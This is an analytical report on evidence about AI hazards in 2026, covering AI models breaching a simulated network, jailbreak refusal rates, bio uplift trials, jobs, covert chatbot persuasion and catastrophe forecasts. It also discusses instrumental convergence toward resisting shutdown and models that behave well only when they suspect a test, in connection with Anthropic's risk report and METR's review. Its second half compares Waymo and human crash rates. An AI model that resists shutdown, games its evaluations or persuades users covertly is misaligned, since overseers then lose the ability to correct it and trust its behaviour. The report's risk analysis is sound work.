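Evidence on cyberattacks has changed faster than evidence on any other hazard. In April 2026 an AI model for the first time completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it the first time the institute tested them, as it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

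| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had several advantages that a real attacker would often lack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network had no security team watching it, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work. All the runs attacked the same network. Twelve successes show that the result wasn't luck, but they are weaker evidence of general hacking ability than successes on twelve different networks would be.

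A broader test gave a lower score. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that in tests it ran with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The percentages depend on how many hard challenges Irregular included, so the increase is more informative than either score.

This difference matters for OpenAI's "Critical" rating, its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI says a model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a broad goal. The institute thinks its results support the rating for both models. The results fit the second criterion better than the first, because they come from a single simulated network rather than many real systems.

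It is harder to measure how much the safeguards reduce the danger. In tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety rules), OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried eight times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the true protection could be much better than in this calculation.

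CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also seen "a marked rise" in actual AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 7 a day in the spring. The number of organisations that could suffer a breach can't have grown sevenfold in six months, so it doesn't explain the rise. The figures are strong evidence that breaches increased but weaker evidence that AI was the reason, because a single flaw in a popular product can cause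 hundreds of breaches within days, and AI's involvement in many of these cases is only suspected.

In 2023, the British public named cybercrime among its three main worries about AI. Nobody knows the rate of AI-enabled cybercrime precisely enough to say whether that worry was too large, but evidence since then has given it more support.

### Biological weapons

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, do well on written biology tests, and many experts fear they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. But laboratory work also takes practical skill, which written tests don't measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues therefore had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

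The researchers randomly gave half of them the internet alone, and the other half the internet plus the leading models from three companies, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone on five tasks that imitate parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Before the results were known, specialists and superforecasters had predicted what that number would be:

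| | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: complete the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Result: completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Result: completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Too few people finished the core tasks for the trial to show that AI doesn't help, though newspaper readers could easily take the result that way. The group with language models was 0.79 times as likely to complete the tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have greatly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

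Hong and colleagues found more signs that language models helped when they looked at partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the group with language models completed the step. They also analyzed all the tasks together and estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is a reasonable best guess rather than a confirmed result.

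The trial offers a rare chance to compare experts' forecasts with a measured result. The experts greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI. They also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial can't reject that figure because it falls inside the interval, so the experts may or may not have overestimated how much AI would help.

During the trial, participants without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while those with access came to think the models helped less. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

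The trial is a poor guide to the danger in late 2026. Its participants mostly used models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Success was probably easier than in real life, because participants had an equipped laboratory and did the steps separately. But they had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for help, so more skilled users might have benefited more.

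More recent evidence is worrying but harder to check. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which test how much a model improves people's performance. Amodei also said the company had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. But filters on released models can fail. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter for chemical and biological dangers.

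Members of the public found messages about weapons of mass destruction more motivating than messages about extinction, but less motivating than messages about jobs. No published rate could show whether they fear such weapons too much.

### Jobs

Governments and companies count workers regularly, so employment has much better records than most AI hazards. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most open to automation by AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is one of the clearest signs of harm to a particular group, though workers overall may have suffered little harm.

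Employment in jobs that AI can do can fall relative to employment in other jobs without anyone becoming unemployed. Suppose 100 young people work in jobs that AI can do and 100 in jobs it can't. If ten of them move from the first kind of job to the second, the groups become 90 and 110. The first is now 18% smaller than the second, although all 200 people have jobs. The ten may still be worse off if their new jobs pay less or don't use their training.

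Studies from other countries make it less clear how much AI has reduced hiring of young people. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but found no discernible fall in the total number employed. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs that AI barely affects, which suggests that a weak economy is at least part of the cause.

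Any effect on total employment could also be slow to appear. If a company that normally replaces a tenth of its staff each year cuts hiring by a fifth, it shrinks by only 2% in the first year. The young people it doesn't hire notice long before the effect shows up in national statistics. So these studies are good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by late 2026, but they are a poor guide to how more capable systems will affect jobs by 2030.

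In the message experiment of October 2025, jobs were the theme most likely to move Americans to act. People who fear for their future work are making a prediction that employment figures for 2026 can't disprove.

### Political persuasion

Secret persuasion by chatbots, which many people worry about, had little effect on political views in a test of 3,160 people (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Whenever a certain economic policy came up in conversation, a chatbot argued against the user's opinion without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

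The difference may be due less to secrecy than to how much each chatbot argued. Most people seldom ask a chatbot about one particular economic policy, so the covert chatbot had few chances to argue, while the open one spent a whole conversation on the subject. A covert chatbot that kept bringing up the policy unprompted might persuade more people, but they would be more likely to notice.

Even a shift of one percentage point can matter. If a company with 100 million users shifted their votes by that much, a million votes could change, enough to decide a close national election. The effect on votes would probably be smaller, because the experiment measured opinions about one policy and party loyalty is usually harder to shift. The experiment still suggests that the danger comes from the size of the audience, since the influence on any one person was slight.

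Open persuasion can also affect what people do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

In Chapman University's survey, Americans ranked harm to the political process as their greatest fear about AI. Hidden manipulation has the traits that psychometric research links to frightening risks, but in this experiment the chatbot changed far more minds when it argued openly.

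### Forecasts of catastrophe

No AI system has killed a tenth of humanity, but that is almost no evidence of how likely such an event is. ChatGPT appeared about four years ago, and four years without a catastrophe can rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only a yearly chance above about 53%, which hardly anyone thought was the true figure.

Analysts therefore rely on forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament that Karger and colleagues describe in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. These were the median forecasts for events caused by AI before 2100:

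| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of humanity dies | 2.1% | 12% |
| Humanity goes extinct | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought a catastrophe was almost six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times as likely. Superforecasters are known for accurately predicting events months or a few years ahead, and it is unclear how well that skill extends to forecasts for 2100. The AI experts knew the technology better, but people who expect disaster from AI may be more likely to become experts on its risks.

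Neither group has done well on the tournament's AI questions that have since been resolved. For example, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and the experts about 9%, that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025.

The institute surveyed both groups again in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asking when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed it would happen this century, the median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. If these answers are typical, the two groups now expect very capable AI at about the same time, so any remaining disagreement about catastrophe must be mostly about what happens after it arrives.

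### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds the most. One of the best they found would be expected to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

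The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go badly wrong. Waiting for evidence may not settle the argument in time to be useful, because most of what would change the participants' minds would come after 2030.

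A second study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found two clusters of beliefs about what AI is. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. Others saw it as an agent that could escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

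An AI system with no goals has no reason to resist being switched off. But being switched off would prevent a system from achieving almost any goal it did have, so a capable system with a goal might try to avoid it, even though nobody taught it to value survival. Safety researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Among Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of the idea or knew only its name.

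Field found that people who knew less about such concepts were also less worried, and suggests that better explanations could help. The survey can't show that knowing less makes people worry less, because people who find the whole subject implausible have less reason to read about it than people who are already frightened. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied. The average scores for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that just seven of them answered those questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship.

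The clusters are also less separate than their names suggest. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since someone can think a risk is smaller than the alarming estimates and still large enough to work on.

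### An outside check on one company's estimate

AI companies also judge the risk from their own systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic thinks that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it hasn't noticed is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if one of those judgments were wrong.

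Anthropic concludes that unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" by combining four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It treats each kind alone as making such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely".

Combining the four kinds of evidence in this way works if they can fail independently. If each kind cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, all four together would cut them to 1/81 of their original value. But a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could look safe on several kinds of evidence at once, and the odds would then fall much less. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

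METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on Anthropic having trained them well or being able to contain them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

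That reassurance will not last if models keep improving, because a strong system, unlike a weak one, is safe only if its aims are good or its safeguards hold. METR found the evidence on both points inadequate. Examples that the company withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to the blog post on the report, Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

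The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

METR had far more access for a second review, on the risk that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

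Such assessments are new. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

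METR's "low" risk estimate doesn't contradict the experts' 12%, because the reviewers judged models that existed in July 2026, while the forecasters considered everything anyone might build before 2100. "Low" is also vague when the possible harm is this severe. A 1% chance of rain is low, but no airline would fly a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. Neither estimate shows that the many Americans who worry about human survival are wrong to worry.

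### Which fears the evidence can correct

General worry about AI is too vague for a measurement to contradict, but researchers can check some particular beliefs:

| Belief | Can the evidence show that it is wrong? |
|---|---|
| AI has already caused mass unemployment | Yes, for the countries studied up to 2026 |
| A chatbot that secretly argues with its users will soon change most of their minds | Probably, for the policy and the eight weeks tested |
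| AI can't break into a network with good security unless someone helps it | Yes, though only with the safeguards off and nobody defending the network |
| With AI, most untrained people could complete the core laboratory steps for making a virus | Yes for the models of mid-2025, but not for current ones |
| AI will probably destroy humanity this century, or certainly won't | No, because only forecasts exist |

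The evidence counts equally clearly against complacency about cyberattacks and alarm about mass unemployment. All of these corrections are temporary because they describe particular systems at a particular time. For example, someone who learned in early 2026 that AI had failed to break into even a small test network was badly out of date by December if they hadn't checked again.

None of these measurements gives a rate of harm per use that a person could compare with that of an everyday alternative. Driverless cars come closest, because their operators record both crashes and miles.

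## Self-driving cars, where fear and crash rates can be compared

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes how many miles its cars travel without a human driver, and federal rules require it to report crashes. Researchers can use this data to compare its crash rate with human drivers' in the same cities. Waymo's cars crash much less often, yet most Americans would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Drivers increasingly trust partial automation, which steers and brakes but needs constant supervision, although there is much less evidence that it makes driving safer.

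### Counting comparable crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers in July 2026. The main difficulty was that people report a smaller share of their crashes than robotaxi companies do. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), drivers don't tell the police about roughly half of all crashes and a third of those that injure someone. Until 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

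Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with federal records of crashes involving every robotaxi company from July 2021 to December 2024, and narrowed them down in steps:

| What remained after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| All records | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicate reports | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation on | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police | 159 (22% of 736) |
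| Those involving a Waymo car | 89 |
| Those involving a Waymo car with no human driver | 64 |

The researchers read the written account of each crash to decide whether a person would report it, imagining that the car had no expensive sensors to damage and no company name on its side. They always counted a crash that set off an airbag, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left. They also counted borderline cases, which made the robotaxis look worse.

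Waymo's cars travelled about 50 million miles without a driver in this period, which gives their crash rate:

64 crashes ÷ 50 million miles ≈ 1.3 crashes per million miles

Human drivers in the same areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.1 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. At the human rate, its cars would have had about 203 crashes.

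The result depends heavily on the judgment about which crashes people would report. Without that judgment, the count for Waymo's driverless cars is 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that rate with police records would make the cars appear to crash almost twice as often as human drivers.

The researchers dismissed 308 of Waymo's 372 crashes as too minor to report, and they would have to be wrong about 139 of those for Waymo's rate to match the human rate. Across all companies, records mentioned the police in 16% of the dismissed crashes. If 16% of Waymo's dismissed crashes were counted, its total would rise to about 113, and its rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

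The advantage varied greatly between cities:

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

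The Austin figure comes from two crashes, when the human rate would have produced 1.9. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human one. In San Francisco, Waymo drove mainly in the city, while the human figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas. If those areas have fewer crashes per mile, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. The Phoenix comparison may overstate it, because Arizona drivers have to report crashes that cause as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

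The study left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. It compared the cars with people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. A careful, sober driver would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so researchers can't easily calculate their crash rate.

### Why fatal crashes remain unsettled

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but this is very weak evidence that they kill fewer people. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) puts the national death rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles, or one death every 91 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce an average of 0.55 deaths, and the chance of none at all would be:

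e^(−0.55) ≈ 58%

Average human drivers would therefore probably have covered the same distance without a death. Even cars twice as deadly as those drivers would have had a 33% chance of doing so.

Waymo's cars have since been present at fatal crashes, and commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reported two such crashes in 127 million miles and quoted a Berkeley researcher who thought this was worse than the human record. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that this calculation counted deaths in one way for Waymo and in another for people. The same two crashes can support three conclusions:

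| Method of counting | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo, against all deaths in human driving | 1 per 64 million miles | 1 per 80 million miles |
| Each vehicle's involvement in a fatal crash | 1 per 64 million miles | 1 per 56 million miles |
| Each death divided among the vehicles involved | 1 per 270 million miles | 1 per 80 million miles |

The top row is misleading because a crash between two human drivers that kills one person counts as one death over the miles driven by both vehicles. The other rows use the same method for Waymo and human drivers, but two fatal Waymo crashes are too few to establish a rate. Waymo's cars do not appear to have caused either crash. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a red light and killed a person in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then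 hit and killed the rider.

A New York report that compared Waymo with professional drivers had the same weakness. It put Waymo's rate of fatal or serious-injury crashes at 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers, based on only three crashes. One of them was the crash at the red light, in which the Waymo was empty and standing still, according to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026). With so few crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Professional drivers are still a sensible comparison, because many Waymo passengers would otherwise have ridden with one.

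Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that self-driving cars will have to drive about two billion miles before their death rate can be clearly compared with that of human drivers. At the 2025 rate, human drivers would cause about 22 deaths over that distance, enough for a large difference to show.

### Waymo's newer figures and their critics

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of 58). The company acknowledges that its cars haven't driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

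Anyone can download the crash data behind these figures, but Waymo's own researchers estimated how often people crash. They assume 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found about 1.5. Waymo's estimate includes an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they make the company look better. With IIHS's human rates and only the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about two thirds, which is still large.

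Another objection is that empty cars have nobody inside to injure. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that IIHS counted were empty, which probably explains part of the fall in injuries. It can't explain all of it, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less common.

Koopman's criticism of software updates is harder to answer. An update can change how every car in the fleet drives overnight, so he thinks companies should restart their safety record after a major one. This would be too strict if most updates are small, since no record would grow long enough to be useful. But a record from before an update is a poor guide to faults the update introduces. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that school officials in Austin documented 19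 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. Passing a stopped bus could kill a child, but it doesn't add to the crash rate if the car hits no one.

Koopman also expects society to judge robotaxis one incident at a time, whatever the overall statistics show. This makes a growing company look more dangerous over time. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, while its crash rate per mile fell.

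### How people feel about driverless cars

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable, and 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

These people aren't necessarily wrong about the crash rate, because Pew asked about comfort and did not mention crashes. It also asked about driverless cars in general, while the good record comes from one company in a few cities with hardly any snow. Some people may know the record and still want a larger advantage. Survey participants in China and South Korea, for example, wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Waymo's cars are about three times as safe by IIHS's count of crashes and between five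 and six times as safe by the company's count of injuries. But the participants were thinking about deaths, and nobody can yet calculate a reliable ratio for those.

Pew found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of everyone else. A ride may reassure people, but people who already liked the idea were also more likely to take one, which could account for the whole difference. If riding changed nobody's mind, Pew's figures imply that about 30% of people who were already that comfortable took a ride, compared with about 3% of other people. That is plausible, since nervous people seldom order a driverless taxi and most Americans live where they can't order one.

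Trust in driverless cars has fallen as the evidence for their safety has grown. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) uses yearly surveys of about 2,000 drivers, who first watched a video about the levels of automation. Level 4 cars, such as Waymo's, drive themselves under certain conditions, and Level 5 cars, which don't exist yet, would drive themselves anywhere. Between 2019 and 2025, drivers' trust in Level 4 and 5 cars to avoid a crash declined, and so did their comfort with Level 5 robotaxis. Comfort with fully automated trains rose, so people weren't turning against automation in general.

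The foundation suggests that news coverage of robotaxi crashes and strange behaviour made people more doubtful. This fits the theory of social amplification, but the foundation did not test the explanation. Another survey, reported in FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025), found a change in the opposite direction over a shorter period. In January 2025, 61% of American drivers were nervous about riding in a self-driving car, down from 66% a year earlier. With samples of about 1,000 people, chance alone could easily produce a fall almost that large.

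### Growing trust in partial automation

Over the same years, more drivers came to prefer partial automation (Level 2) to the other levels, think it was the safest, and trust it to avoid a crash. In 2025, 47% were very or extremely concerned that a Level 2 system might malfunction, compared with 81% for Level 5. Some of that difference is reasonable, because an attentive driver can correct a Level 2 car's mistakes. The difference also fits the finding that people fear a danger more when they can't control it.

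IIHS (2024) reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with different equipment. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction for the Rogues and no significant extra benefit for the BMWs.

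Police records seemed more encouraging, but better headlights probably explain part of the advantage they showed for partial automation. Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, while those with only emergency braking, warnings and adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer. The apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for it. The IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino then found that the differences were greatest in the dark, and Rogues with partial automation were also more likely to have good headlights.

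A driver who feels safest in a car with partial automation may therefore be right that the car is safer but wrong to credit the automation. Such cars usually also have emergency braking, which does prevent crashes. The mistake becomes dangerous when the driver believes that the automation can drive unsupervised.

These studies can't show that partial automation is useless or harmful. Neither IIHS nor HLDI knew whether drivers had switched it on when they crashed, and the cars were 2013 to 2019 models, so newer systems may be better. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cites research suggesting that these systems can improve safety, provided that drivers use them correctly and consistently. Many drivers don't. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) surveyed about 600 regular users and asked whether they were comfortable treating their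 car as fully self-driving:

| System | Users comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|
| Cadillac Super Cruise | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | 42% |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 12% |

None of these systems could safely replace a driver. IIHS suspects that design and marketing contributed to the differences. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its advertisements showed them clapping along to a song. The name "Autopilot" also overstates what the car can do. But the three groups of owners differed in age and sex, so the systems may not account for all of the differences.

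### Why supervising a reliable system is difficult

A driver who supervises partial automation has to watch for mistakes that the system seldom makes. Each uneventful mile makes watching seem less necessary and more boring, so the driver looks at a phone for a moment. Usually nothing goes wrong, and the next look lasts longer. When the system does make a mistake, the driver has to notice it, understand it and take control, perhaps within a few seconds. Researchers call it overreliance when people leave a system unsupervised even though its error rate is too high for that.

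Overreliance can make a better system more dangerous. Take two invented systems, and suppose every mistake that the driver misses causes a crash:

| | Older system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Serious mistakes | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| Mistakes the driver misses | 1% | 20% |
| Crashes | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 per 50,000 miles |

The improved system makes a tenth as many mistakes but causes twice as many crashes, because its driver has stopped paying close attention. Waymo's driverless cars avoid this problem, since they don't rely on a passenger to notice mistakes.

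Two month-long studies of real drivers found signs of this loss of attention. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes how IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to volunteers and recorded their behavior. All three groups of Volvo drivers, 29 people in total, ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than when driving unaided. Two of the groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but it was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

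In the other study, 14 people drove a Tesla about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time to stop the alarm. They also looked away from the road more often around the alerts.

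The Tesla study probably overstates how often drivers were inattentive, because in about half the alerts the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Both studies were also small, and neither measured crashes. But the Tesla drivers' quick responses show that a car's alerts can train people to move the wheel without training them to watch the road.

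### What happened to Cruise

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had to stop its driverless service after a crash that a human driver started. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian, then drove about 20 feet to the kerb with the person trapped underneath. The pedestrian survived and received a settlement of about $10 million, according to Zipper.

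Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first reports to federal regulators. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service everywhere. California regulators later fined the company for not being fully truthful, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

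The software was designed to pull over after a collision, so any other Cruise car might have dragged a person the same way. That danger alone was a good reason to stop the cars for a while. But one crash can't show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers overall. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes involving driverless Cruise cars that a person would have reported to the police. They thought the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 9 (22%), compared with 10 of Waymo's 64 (16%). That difference could easily be due to chance, and without comparable mileage data for Cruise, they couldn't calculate its crash rate.

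A later Waymo crash suggests that honesty also matters. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator, recorded that Waymo reported the crash the same day. Federal officials opened investigations, but Waymo kept operating. Its openness may not have been the deciding factor, because the child had only minor injuries and Waymo had a much longer safety record than Cruise. A severe crash might end a programme even if the company conceals nothing. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber's self-driving programme also shut down after a single notorious crash, in which a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

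Danger and dishonesty are hard to separate, because regulators depend on companies to tell them what their cars did. A company that hides part of one crash may have hidden others, so its cars could be more dangerous than regulators think. Regulators therefore had good reason to worry more about Cruise's cars when they learned about the omission. The concealment probably also made the suspension last longer, since a company can fix a software fault much faster than it can regain a regulator's trust. It is less clear that the concealment ended the business. General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so Cruise might have closed even if it had told regulators everything on the first day.

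## How users judge the AI tools they rely on

No published figure for chatbots is comparable to the crash rates published for cars, so people who ask a chatbot about a rash, a contract or a piece of code have to judge it mostly from experience, and they don't notice all of its mistakes. Some trust it too much and act on wrong answers, while others are too wary and ignore correct ones. Many people also use AI every day while worrying about what it will do to the world.

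### Why worried people use AI every day

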